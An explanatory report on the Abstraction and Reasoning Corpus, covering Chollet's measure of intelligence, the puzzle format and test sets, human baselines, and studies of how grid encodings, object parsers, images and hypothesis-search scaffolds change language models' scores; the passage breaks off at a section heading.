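# The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus: how prompts and scaffolds change language models' scores, and whether the gains show generalisation

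## What the puzzles measure and how a language model is given one

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles that test how well a person or program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find that rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the collection in 2019. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 because it has two successors. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder puzzles in the same format, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, maintains all three and runs a leaderboard and a prize competition.

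For several years, machines did poorly on puzzles that people found easy. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. The best score was still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Late in 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% at far greater expense. o3 is a reasoning model, which means that its developers trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers. By 2026, the leading models could solve nearly all of the original set.

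Better models account for some of that rise, and the scaffolds people built around them account for the rest. A *scaffold* is everything that someone adds around an unchanged model to help it, including instructions, hints, a different way of writing down the grid, repeated calls, a program that runs the model's code, and a memory for its notes. A good scaffold can raise a score substantially, but whether the gain shows generalisation depends on what ARC is supposed to measure. Chollet was unusually explicit about that.

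### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses chess to warn against inferring a machine's general ability from its skill at one task. In the 1970s many researchers thought a program would need planning, perception and several kinds of learning to play chess well, because human players use all of these. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by other means, and its makers had learned little beyond how to build a chess program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. That inference fails for a machine whose makers could program the skill in directly.

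They can do so with prior knowledge or with experience, and Chollet speaks of "buying" skill with either. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ test question and writes a program that produces it, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. In the case of experience, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one can master any video game, provided that someone can generate unlimited examples to fill it. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 beat top human players after 45,000 years of play, yet within days of its public release much weaker players had found reliable ways to defeat it.

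So Chollet defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency: how much new skill a system gets out of what it started with and what it has experienced since, over a range of tasks that call for adaptation. In outline, each task contributes

$$\text{expected value of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the measure averages these contributions over all the tasks in the range, with a weight for how much each task matters.

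The terms have exact definitions, which rest on algorithmic complexity. Write H(a) for the length of the shortest program that outputs a string a, and H(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that outputs a when it gets b for free. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task well enough, T the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples, and I the system as it stands before training. Then

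$$\text{priors} = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid I)}{H(S)} \qquad\qquad \text{generalisation difficulty} = \frac{H(S \mid T, I)}{H(S)}$$

Priors and generalisation difficulty both lie between 0 and 1. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing, given both the initial system and a program that fits the training examples. (Chollet's formula and his discussion of it both treat this as the share left over, but his wording mistakenly calls it the share "explained by" the two.) Experience is the sum, over all steps, of the relevant information in each new example that the system had not yet absorbed.

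These definitions matter because a scaffold is part of I. Suppose a puzzle turns on objects sliding until they touch something, and the scaffold's prompt includes the sentence "objects may slide until they touch something". If the model had no such notion, the sentence adds to the system's priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty. If the model then solves the puzzle, its score rises, but the system's intelligence under Chollet's measure can fall. If the model's weights already held the notion and the sentence only prompted the model to use it, the priors hardly change, because Chollet counts information that is present in the system whether or not the system can use it. The extra skill is then a real gain in how well the system uses what it has. The prompt and the score can be the same in both cases, so they don't show which one occurred.

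Nobody can calculate these quantities for a language model. There is no general procedure for computing H, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge is impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems that start from similar priors. The formula also leaves out how much computing a system uses, which he treats as a separate kind of efficiency. That omission matters now that OpenAI's o3 preview has needed an estimated $200 per puzzle to score 76% and $20,000 per puzzle to score 88%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, found that systems of similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

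### New to the system, or new to its developer as well

Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation, and this distinction bears even more directly on scaffolds. *System-centric generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system. Machine learning usually measures this kind by holding back some of the data for a test. *Developer-aware generalisation* counts the developer as part of the system, so the situations must be new to both the system and the people who built it.

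A prompt writer might read several hundred public ARC puzzles, note which kinds of rule recur, and list them in the prompt (mirror, recolour, move until contact). If a model given this prompt then solves a hidden puzzle about contact, it shows system-centric generalisation, because the puzzle was new to the model. The success is only weak evidence of developer-aware generalisation, which Chollet designed ARC to measure, because the prompt writer had anticipated that kind of rule.

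Chollet also sorts generalisation by how far it extends. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalise at all, because it never meets a position it has not already checked. A classifier trained on many pictures of cats and dogs shows *local* generalisation when it recognises new ones. *Broad* generalisation covers a family of tasks, including ones the designers could not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. *Extreme* generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and Chollet's only example is living things, especially humans. ARC is meant to test broad generalisation. If a scaffold works because its author anticipated the rules, the test measures something closer to local generalisation, whatever the score.

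*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. It grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet himself offers the definition as a useful one among many, and he lists among ARC's weaknesses that nobody had established whether success on it predicts success at anything else. The dispute matters less for judging scaffolds, because one can reject the definition and still want to know whether the model or the prompt's author found the rule.

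### Core knowledge

Every test relies on some prior knowledge, so Chollet wrote down what solvers of ARC would need and kept the list short. He drew it from the theory of *core knowledge* in developmental psychology, which holds that people start life with a few basic systems for making sense of the world. Solvers should be able to see objects as connected wholes that persist when partly covered and that affect one another by touching. They should also be able to count and compare small numbers, up to about ten, and to recognise lines, symmetry, rotation, inside and outside. Some puzzles are easier for a solver who sees a pair of grids as the start and end of a purposeful movement, such as a line finding its way to a target. The puzzles don't use language, facts about the world or learned symbols such as arrows.

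This makes the test reasonably fair for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), children typically have these notions by age four. A language model has more prior knowledge than the test assumes, because it has been trained on a large part of what people have written, including computer code for rotating and mirroring grids and possibly many discussions of ARC itself. Chollet's 2019 paper states that a test built on a given set of priors should not be used to benchmark systems with more extensive ones, and hardly any language model meets that condition. The scores are still informative about what models can do, but they cannot support the comparison with people that ARC was originally designed for, and a scaffold that adds further knowledge takes the test further from that purpose.

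### The format, and a toy puzzle

A puzzle, called a *task* in the literature, usually has three *demonstration pairs*, though two to five is typical. Each pair consists of an input grid and its correct output grid. The pairs are followed by one or more test inputs, usually one, for which the solver must produce the output. A grid can have any size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and every cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to choose the output grid's height and width as well as its contents, and gets no credit if even one cell is wrong. Blind guessing is hopeless because even a 3 by 3 output has a billion possible fillings.

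The original rules allowed three tries per test input, in case a puzzle was slightly ambiguous or the solver made a careless mistake. The present rules allow two, and the resulting measure is called *pass@2*. A test input counts as solved if either submitted grid is exactly right, and a puzzle counts as solved only if all its test inputs are.

From here on, this report uses a puzzle small enough to follow by eye. Each grid is a single row of six cells, where 0 is the black background, 2 is red and 5 is grey.

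| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 0 0 5 0 0 | 0 0 2 5 0 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0 0 2 0 5 0 | 0 0 0 2 5 0 |
| Test | 2 0 0 0 5 0 | ? |

The rule "move red until it touches grey" fits both pairs, and on the test it gives 0 0 0 2 5 0, the correct answer. Pair 1 alone also suggests "move red two cells right", but on pair 2 that rule would put red on top of grey and give 0 0 0 0 2 0. On the test it would give 0 0 2 0 5 0. Chollet's paper includes a full-sized puzzle on the same idea, in which a red object moves towards a blue one until they meet.

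The toy puzzle shares two difficulties with the real ones. The first is that its examples don't fully determine the rule. "Put red in the cell just left of grey" also fits both pairs and solves the test, and the two rules give different outputs only when red starts to the right of grey. Given 0 0 0 5 0 2, the contact rule produces 0 0 0 5 2 0 and the other rule produces 0 0 2 5 0 0. With two tries, a solver that could not decide between them could submit both and score in full. The second and worse difficulty is that a solver can get full marks without finding any rule, because the correct answer to the test happens to be identical to the output of pair 2 and could be copied from it. Real puzzles seldom allow anything so crude, but a correct grid is always only indirect evidence that the solver found the rule.

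### How the puzzle reaches a language model

People look at coloured squares. A language model that works on text gets digits. In the data files each grid is a list of rows and each row a list of numbers from 0 to 9, so the toy puzzle looks like this:

```
train: input [[2,0,0,5,0,0]]  output [[0,0,2,5,0,0]]
       input [[0,0,2,0,5,0]]  output [[0,0,0,2,5,0]]
test:  input [[2,0,0,0,5,0]]
```

A taller grid has more rows inside the outer brackets. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* points out that the choice of colour for each digit is arbitrary. Nothing in a puzzle depends on 2 being red or on 5 being greater than 2.

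This encoding preserves all the information in a grid but not its two-dimensional layout. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and its neighbour to the right are adjacent in the text, while the cell directly below comes 30 digits later. A vertical line that a person sees at a glance becomes identical digits spaced evenly through a long string. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, observes in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that people naturally use vision on these grids, although Chollet did not think of ARC as a visual domain. Whether or not he was right, how the grids are presented to a model affects its score.

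*LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* tests how much grid size affects a model's score. o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, received enlarged versions of 39 puzzles it had solved at the first try, and it solved 8. Some loss was to be expected, since the 39 were picked for success and a few of those successes must have been lucky, but a fall to 8 is too large for luck alone. The rules had stayed the same, so scores with the plain encoding partly measure how well a model handles long strings of digits. A better encoding can therefore raise a score without making the model any better at finding rules or giving it any of the rules.

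The text around the digits can be very short. The ARC-AGI-2 prompt in EvalScope, a software toolkit for testing language models, begins with "You are an expert at abstract reasoning and pattern recognition". The only other text before the puzzle is one sentence explaining that the model will get example pairs, must figure out the transformation and apply it to a new input. The prompt doesn't mention objects, contact or symmetry, and it has no instruction to write down the rule or test a candidate rule against the demonstration pairs.

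ARC Prize uses a similarly minimal setup to test commercial models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Under its testing policy, a model receives the task and returns a grid, with no agent software around it and, by default, no tools such as code execution. ARC Prize says its aim is that no test-taker, human or machine, should benefit from extra information, context or strategy. It encourages researchers to build scaffolds, but a scaffold's gain has to be measured against the model's score without one. The comparison is fair only if the model, its reasoning setting and the puzzles are the same. The number of tries should match too, since a scaffold that calls the model fifty times and then picks two answers has had far more chances than a model that answers twice.

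### Public and hidden puzzles

The puzzles come in sets that differ in who can see them.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Open to all, for practice and for training models |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Open to all, for researchers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Unpublished; ARC Prize sends them to commercial models under test |
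| Private | 100 | 120 | Unpublished; ARC Prize uses them to rank offline competition entries |

The training puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 include many from ARC-AGI-1 and are mostly easier than the evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize invites developers to train on them in *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the page that hosts the data. It asks developers to keep away from the evaluation puzzles while they work, and counts both looking at those puzzles and repeatedly adjusting a program in response to its score on them as leaks. Developers can easily do both when the program is a prompt, because improving a prompt largely consists of reading failures and rewording.

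The semi-private set exists because testing a commercial model requires ARC Prize to send the puzzles to the model's company over the internet, after which their secrecy depends on that company. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain the data, but admits that some leakage may occur over time. The private puzzles never leave ARC Prize's control, but information about them can still leak through published scores. All the main ARC-AGI-1 competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the competitions disclosed around 10,000 scores on them, each giving a small hint about which changes to a program help.

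ARC Prize compares a scaffold's public score with its semi-private score before certifying the result. On ARC-AGI-1, it allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points because the public puzzles are easier. On ARC-AGI-2, whose makers used human results to match the sets for difficulty, the limit is 3 points. A wide gap suggests that the solver is fitted to the public puzzles. A narrow gap does not establish that the solver generalises, because it would also appear if both sets had leaked.

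### How people do on the same puzzles

For ARC-AGI-1, the common summary "humans score 100%" refers to the combined result of two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and between them solved every one. Two people, presumably skilled at such puzzles, are a weak baseline for human performance. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, which describes an early scaffold, cites a figure of 85% for paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and notes that it applies to the easier training puzzles.

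Between November 2024 and May 2025, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, many of them with no technical background. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. After a short tutorial on the interface, they worked through puzzles in random order. They made 13,405 attempts at individual test inputs and solved 62%, with a median time of 2.2 minutes for successful attempts. Neither occupation nor experience with programming or mathematics was clearly related to success, which fits the claim that the puzzles need little special knowledge.

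The researchers then removed the puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. People succeeded in 66% of their attempts at test inputs on the remaining puzzles, or 75% when the results are averaged by puzzle. These figures probably understate people's ability a little, because looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, even if the person only glanced at it and moved on.

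The leaderboard's "Human Panel" score of 100% comes from the filter, which kept only puzzles solved by at least two of the two to ten people who tried them. It shows that people can solve every puzzle, but it is not an individual's score, since no single person took the whole set. A machine can therefore beat the average person and still score well below the panel. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a scaffolded solver that reached 72.9% on the semi-private set in February 2026, which is above the average for people tested in the conference room.

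### Four checks on a scaffold's gain

When a scaffold raises a model's score, four questions help to sort the model's own generalisation from what its author or its training supplied.

1. Does the gain hold on puzzles that neither the model nor the author has seen?
2. Does it hold on kinds of rule that the author did not foresee?
3. Can the model state the rule behind its answer?
4. Can it use that rule again, on other grids and for other purposes?

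It is hard to guarantee that a puzzle is new to a model, even with hidden test sets. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* says it is well known that many leading models have been trained on data from the code-sharing site GitHub, where solutions to the public evaluation puzzles are publicly available. Training on the test puzzles or close relatives of them, known as contamination, inflates scores both with and without a scaffold. The measured gain from the scaffold can then be too small, if the model could already recall the answers unaided, or too large, if the scaffold mainly helps it recall them. Hidden puzzles reduce this problem considerably but don't eliminate it, because they may still resemble thousands of practice puzzles. Chollet and colleagues argue that the performance of current reasoning models still depends on how well their training covered the domain.

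A gain on hidden puzzles can still reflect the author's foresight. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, most of the successful entries were brute-force searches through combinations of grid operations. The best of them solved 20% of the private puzzles, and 49% were solved by at least one entry. The entrants had not seen these puzzles, but they had included operations that could solve many of them. When a prompt contains a written list of rules, a more informative test is to compare the gain on puzzles that the list covers with the gain on those it does not. If the score rises only on the covered puzzles, the gain came from the rules in the list. A rise on the others would mean that the prompt had changed how the model searches. Sorting the puzzles takes judgement, because a rule as loose as "objects move" covers almost anything, so it is best done by someone who has not seen the results.

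Asking for the rule catches answers like the copied grid in the toy puzzle, because a stated rule such as "red moves until it touches grey" can be tested on another grid. A program is better still, because a computer can run it on new examples. Asking for the rule can also show that a model found a sound rule but made a careless mistake in one cell, in which case the plain score gives it too little credit. A stated rule is still imperfect evidence, because a model may reach its answer in one way and write a plausible description of another.

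The last check is therefore whether a model can also use the rule in other tasks. Someone who has understood the toy puzzle can turn 0 2 0 0 0 5 into 0 0 0 0 2 5, can see that 2 0 0 5 0 0 → 0 2 0 5 0 0 breaks the rule, and can repair it. They can also work backwards from 0 0 0 2 5 0 to a possible input. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five leading models on tasks like these, using the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a Python program, which the researchers ran on hundreds of new grids. In separate sessions, it had to sort valid pairs from corrupted ones, invent a new pair, repair a broken one and find an input for a given output. On the ordinary test, the three proprietary models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles. Each of the five models passed all five of the other tasks on between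 21% and 58% of the puzzles.

Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time, even if it understood every rule. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort to save money, so the figures may understate what they can do. However, the puzzles were public and several of the models had probably trained on them, which may have raised their scores. On 50 new, somewhat harder puzzles that Beger and colleagues wrote by hand, the models passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. Models that had written a correct program for a rule also frequently broke that rule in the other tasks, which is the finding hardest to explain by the number of tasks.

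## Describing the grid as objects instead of digits

When a model receives a grid as rows of text, any object more than one row tall is split across lines. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much this hurt GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and tried to fix it by having another program pick out the objects first. GPT-4 is weak by present standards, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments partly separate trouble with reading a grid from trouble with finding a rule.

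The researchers chose 50 puzzles they considered easy because their earlier program, ARGA, had already solved them. ARGA uses no machine learning. It divides a grid into objects and then searches through combinations of 15 hand-written operations on them. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same puzzles as text, in several formats. GPT-4 solved 5 of the 50 when the grids were written as digits with nothing between them and the prompt contained no worked examples of other puzzles. It solved 13, its highest score, when the grids were written as colour words separated by a vertical bar and the prompt contained two worked examples. In that format it also solved 81 of the 400 public training puzzles.

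Even the 13 successes look doubtful. The researchers judged that GPT-4 explained the rule correctly for only 3 of them and incorrectly for another 3. It gave no explanation for the other 7, although the worked examples in the prompt had shown it how to give one.

### Objects cut up by lines of text

Xu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was losing track of objects whose cells were far apart in the text. They tested this with three kinds of rule, which they called fill, move and pile. For each kind, they made 50 puzzles with horizontal objects and rotated them by 90 degrees to make 50 with vertical objects. The table shows how many of each 50 GPT-4 solved when given the grid as text and when given the object list described below.

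| Kind of rule | Text, horizontal | Text, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

A quarter turn does not make the rule any harder, so a fall from 46 to 1 can hardly be a failure of reasoning. The fall also suggests a simple remedy, which is to write the grid out column by column. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* mentions earlier work in which its author and colleagues let GPT-4 and other models try each puzzle both by rows and by columns. This as much as doubled the models' scores, although swapping rows for columns adds no information about the puzzle.

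For the second test, Xu and colleagues built 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles whose grids are a single row, so that every object stays in one piece. It has 50 puzzles for each of 18 kinds of rule. GPT-4 solved 374 of the 900 from plain text, or 42%, compared with 26% of the 50 ordinary puzzles. One-row puzzles are also shorter and simpler, so the comparison is loose, and 42% is still poor for puzzles this easy. GPT-4 moved a block by one cell correctly in 33 puzzles out of 50, but by three cells in only 12. It solved 11 of the 50 puzzles in which a block moves until it touches a green cell, a rule nearly identical to the toy puzzle's. Broken-up objects were a large part of GPT-4's trouble with two-dimensional grids, but it also had difficulties that one-row grids did not remove.

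### What the parser does for the model

The next step was to take the reading of the grid away from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues ran the first half of ARGA, the part that finds objects, and gave the model its output as a list. In that style, the toy puzzle becomes:

```
Pair 1  input:   red, size 1, cell 1     grey, size 1, cell 4
        output:  red, size 1, cell 3     grey, size 1, cell 4
Pair 2  input:   red, size 1, cell 3     grey, size 1, cell 5
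        output:  red, size 1, cell 4     grey, size 1, cell 5
Test    input:   red, size 1, cell 1     grey, size 1, cell 5
```

The parser has already treated black as background, grouped the other cells into objects and worked out their positions. The model only has to notice that grey stays where it is and red ends up one cell before it. The model's answer is also shorter, because Xu and colleagues accepted a correct list of objects as a solution. GPT-4 could write "red at cell 4, grey at cell 5" instead of the whole row. The list also makes it easier to read the rule as arithmetic, with red's position becoming grey's minus one, than as red sliding until it touches grey, because the list gives positions as numbers and contains nothing about sliding or touching.

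With object lists, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 puzzles instead of 13, and 757 of the 900 one-row puzzles instead of 374. Its score on the kind that resembles the toy puzzle rose from 11 to 37. The difference between horizontal and vertical objects almost disappeared. Scores hardly changed on two kinds of one-row puzzle, mirroring a block (10 to 13) and recolouring blocks according to whether their length is odd or even (16 to 13). In these, the model still had to find and apply an idea that a list of objects does not contain. Adding relations between objects to the best format lowered the score on the 50 puzzles from 23 to 16.

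GPT-4's explanations also improved, and the researchers now accepted the rule it gave for 20 of its 23 correct answers. Their marking was generous, though. For one puzzle, they accepted both the rule GPT-4 wrote when working from text, that the coloured objects move one row down, and the rule it wrote from the object list, that the object moves one pixel to the right.

### Whether the parser gives away part of the test

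Seeing objects is the first item on Chollet's list of core knowledge. If ARC tests whether a system has that knowledge, a parser that supplies it does part of the test for the language model. Xu and colleagues partly concede this objection, since they credit their result to ARGA and the language model together.

The object list that Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 could carry a hint about the puzzle's rule. ARGA's parser has several hand-designed ways of dividing a grid into objects, because an object may be a patch of one colour in one puzzle and a shape with several colours in another. Deciding which division matters is often part of solving the puzzle. Xu and colleagues used the division that ARGA had selected as best for generating a solution to that puzzle, and on the 50 easy puzzles ARGA had found the solution.

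The scores on the full training set support this worry. Object lists raised GPT-4's total there from 81 to 97 out of 400. If the 50 easy puzzles contributed the same results to that total as they did on their own, they account for 10 of the 16 extra solutions. The other 350 went from 68 solved to 74, or from 19% to 21%, although GPT-4 had not done much worse on them than on the easy puzzles before it was given object lists. The benefit was not confined to puzzles ARGA had solved, since the total also rose from 35 to 45 on Mini-ARC, a set of 149 similar puzzles on 5 by 5 grids. But the gain was by far the largest on the puzzles where ARGA's way of describing objects was already known to work.

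One reply to the objection is that people get the same help from their eyes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, point out that an ARC puzzle is far harder for people when printed as nested lists of digits. They give an example rather than an experiment, but few readers who try it will disagree. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* adds evidence from about ten paid workers per puzzle, whose success did not depend on grid size. Language models before o3 mostly failed once the demonstration grids had more than about 512 cells in total, while o3 could handle up to about 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,000, so a model that learns to read grids of that size can gain many points at once.

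This reply works well for perception in general. Chollet assumed that solvers could see objects and wanted to test what they would do with them, so a model that cannot see a vertical line lacks a skill he took for granted. The reply works less well for a parser tuned to each puzzle, because the tuning relies on knowing the solution, which people don't know when they first group cells into objects.

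Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own descriptions, so nobody chose them to suit the puzzle's rule. The model described each image in a Mini-ARC puzzle separately, so that it could not compare inputs with outputs, and then tried to solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. It solved 30 of the 149 puzzles, up from 12 when it worked from the images alone. The prompt did direct it to things like objects, shapes and colours when describing the images.

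The researchers also read the model's reasoning on 50 puzzles. Perception errors fell from 39 to 24, while errors in working out the rule rose from 4 to 9. GPT-4o correctly read some puzzles it had previously misread, but still could not solve them. The figure of 39 probably exaggerates the share of failures due to perception, because the researchers assigned each failure to the earliest mistake they found. If the model misread a grid but would have missed the rule anyway, the failure was counted as a perception error.

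### Images for finding the rule, text for applying it

Giving the model pictures of the grids worked poorly in 2023. Xu and colleagues pasted images of their 50 puzzles into ChatGPT by hand, and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, solved only 2. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) found that images now helped with one half of the task but still hurt performance on the other.

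The researchers split each puzzle into two steps. In the first, the model saw the demonstration pairs, either as nested lists of digits or as coloured grids, and stated the rule. In a second call, it applied the rule to the test input, which was also shown in one of those two forms. The second prompt included the demonstration pairs again and told the model to check the rule against them and replace it if it was wrong. The researchers used the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and allowed one answer per puzzle. The table shows the percentage correct.

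| Model | Text, single step | Rule from text, applied in text | Rule from images, applied in text | Rule from images, applied in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.25 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.25 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

For the two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, stating the rule in a separate step made almost no difference when everything stayed in text. Showing them the pairs as images added 3 to 3.5 points, or 12 to 14 puzzles. Part of this small gain may be chance, since the paper elsewhere gives o4-mini's text-only score as 40.5% instead of 42.25%, but all three models gained. The loss from applying the rule in images is much too large to be chance. In large images, the models confused cells with their neighbours, and one wrong cell fails the puzzle.

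In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o concluded from digits that the rule was to select the most common number, but correctly concluded from images that it was to keep the large connected blocks of colour. The first answer takes no account of where the numbers are in the grid, which is much the same failure that Xu and colleagues had found in GPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues then drew the model's answer as an image and asked the model to judge whether it fitted the demonstration pairs, with up to three rounds of correction. Together the two changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 35% to 42.25%, o4-mini from 42.25% to 46.75% and GPT-4o from 8.25% to 14.5%. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL gained only 2 points. Some of the gain could come from having more attempts, but three rounds of checking in text added only 0.5 to 1 point.

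The image is a cleaner scaffold than the object list. The program turns each digit into a coloured square and draws white lines between the squares, in the same way for every puzzle. The image therefore contains none of its designers' knowledge of ARC rules, and any gain from it comes from what the model finds itself.

Researchers still find the best choice of picture by trial and error. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, gave models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same grids in four text formats and five image sizes. Text was better for exact positions and images for shapes, and the model followed instructions most accurately with both. The study covered only five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Land, whose solver also combines text with images, found in early experiments that slightly distorted pictures worked better than pixel-perfect ones.

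### Small models, and whether the encoding still matters

None of these experiments can fully separate the size and layout of a grid from the difficulty of its rule, because each ARC puzzle exists only once. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, avoided this problem by using programs that generate any number of puzzles on the same rule. They trained three small models on 123 rules, with 50 examples of each, using either small grids (up to 15 by 15) or larger ones, then tested them on new puzzles for 118 of the same rules. Qwen3 has 1.7 billion parameters, T5Gemma has about 2 billion, and Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion but uses only 2.7 billion at a time. The scores are percentages.

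| Model | Trained small, tested small | Trained small, tested large | Trained large, tested large | Trained large, tested small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 68.5 | 24.3 | 65.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 45.0 |

Qwen3 solved 65% of the large grids after training on grids of that size, but only 24% after training on small grids with the same rules. What it had learned about each rule was partly tied to the length of the text. It did even worse on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where it never solved more than 3.5%, compared with 54% of new puzzles from kinds of rule it had trained on.

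The form of the answer and of the prompt also changed the scores. When the models had to write a Python program instead of the output grid, Qwen3 rose from 44.3% to 52.3% and Qwen1.5-MoE from 33.7% to 59.0%. A program spares the model from writing out every cell, the step where images had failed for Zhang and colleagues. Adding descriptions of the grids and the transformation in ordinary language helped much less. It did not improve Qwen1.5-MoE's programs, and it cut Qwen3's program score from 52.3% to 42.4%. In a separate comparison, going from one demonstration pair to four raised Qwen3 from 36.7% to 51.9% but lowered T5Gemma from 43.6% to 23.4%, possibly because T5Gemma can take in less text. Nishat and colleagues trained the models separately for each answer format and did not test object lists, so their results indicate how fragile small models are but are only indirect evidence of what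 a large model needs.

The encoding matters much less on the original puzzles for the leading models of 2026, because they already solve nearly all of them. It probably still matters when the scene is large. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a single trial of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of an ARC-AGI-3 game. The model failed to finish the level in 200 to 300 moves when it received each 64 by 64 frame as raw numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 moves when it received each frame as an image.

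## Asking the model to write hypotheses before it answers

Some scaffolds require the model to write a *hypothesis*, a candidate rule in words or code, before it produces a grid. In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) built such a scaffold around GPT-4 and raised its score on 100 ARC puzzles from 17% to 30%. The scores are long out of date, but the experiment is still worth examining closely because the researchers also tested the scaffold with parts removed.

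### From 64 written rules to one program

Wang and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 400 public training puzzles and allowed one answer per puzzle.

1. GPT-4 reads the demonstration pairs as grids of digits and writes a hypothesis in words. It describes the input, the size of the output and how to get from one to the other. The researchers collect 64 hypotheses per puzzle.
2. GPT-4 sorts the 64 hypotheses into eight groups and writes one rule to summarise each group. In another version, a person picks out a correct hypothesis, if there is one.
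3. For each surviving rule, GPT-4 writes eight Python programs. It sees the demonstration pairs again while it does so.
4. A computer runs the programs on the demonstration inputs. If a program reproduces every output, the scaffold uses it on the test input.
5. If no program does, GPT-4 gets its failed programs back with the error message, or with the wrong grid beside the right one, and revises them. After three rounds, the scaffold settles for the program that gets the most pairs right.

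The summaries in step 2 exist only to save money. Testing one hypothesis could cost $1.50, so testing all 64 could have cost nearly $100 per puzzle.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in each version. A dash means that the paper reports no such run.

| What GPT-4 did | No feedback | Up to three rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the grid directly | 17 | – |
| Wrote the grid after a rule in words | 19 | – |
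| Wrote 64 programs, with no rule in words | 23 | – |
| Wrote programs from its own summarised rules | 24 | 30 |
| Wrote programs from its own rule, picked by a person | 26 | 33 |
| Wrote programs from a rule written by a person | 38 | 45 |

The program that won the 2020 competition, which uses no language model, solved 43 of the same 100 puzzles.

GPT-4 had trouble both finding rules and turning them into code. It made 64 attempts at a rule for each of 100 puzzles, and a person checking them found a correct rule for only 49 puzzles. GPT-4 turned the rule into a correct program for 33 of those 49. Some failures came from loose wording. One human-written rule mentioned a "color pattern" on the left of the grid, which GPT-4 wrongly took to mean the first three columns. GPT-4's own rule for that puzzle mentioned a 3 by 3 coloured square, and its program based on that rule worked.

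### How the check catches a wrong rule

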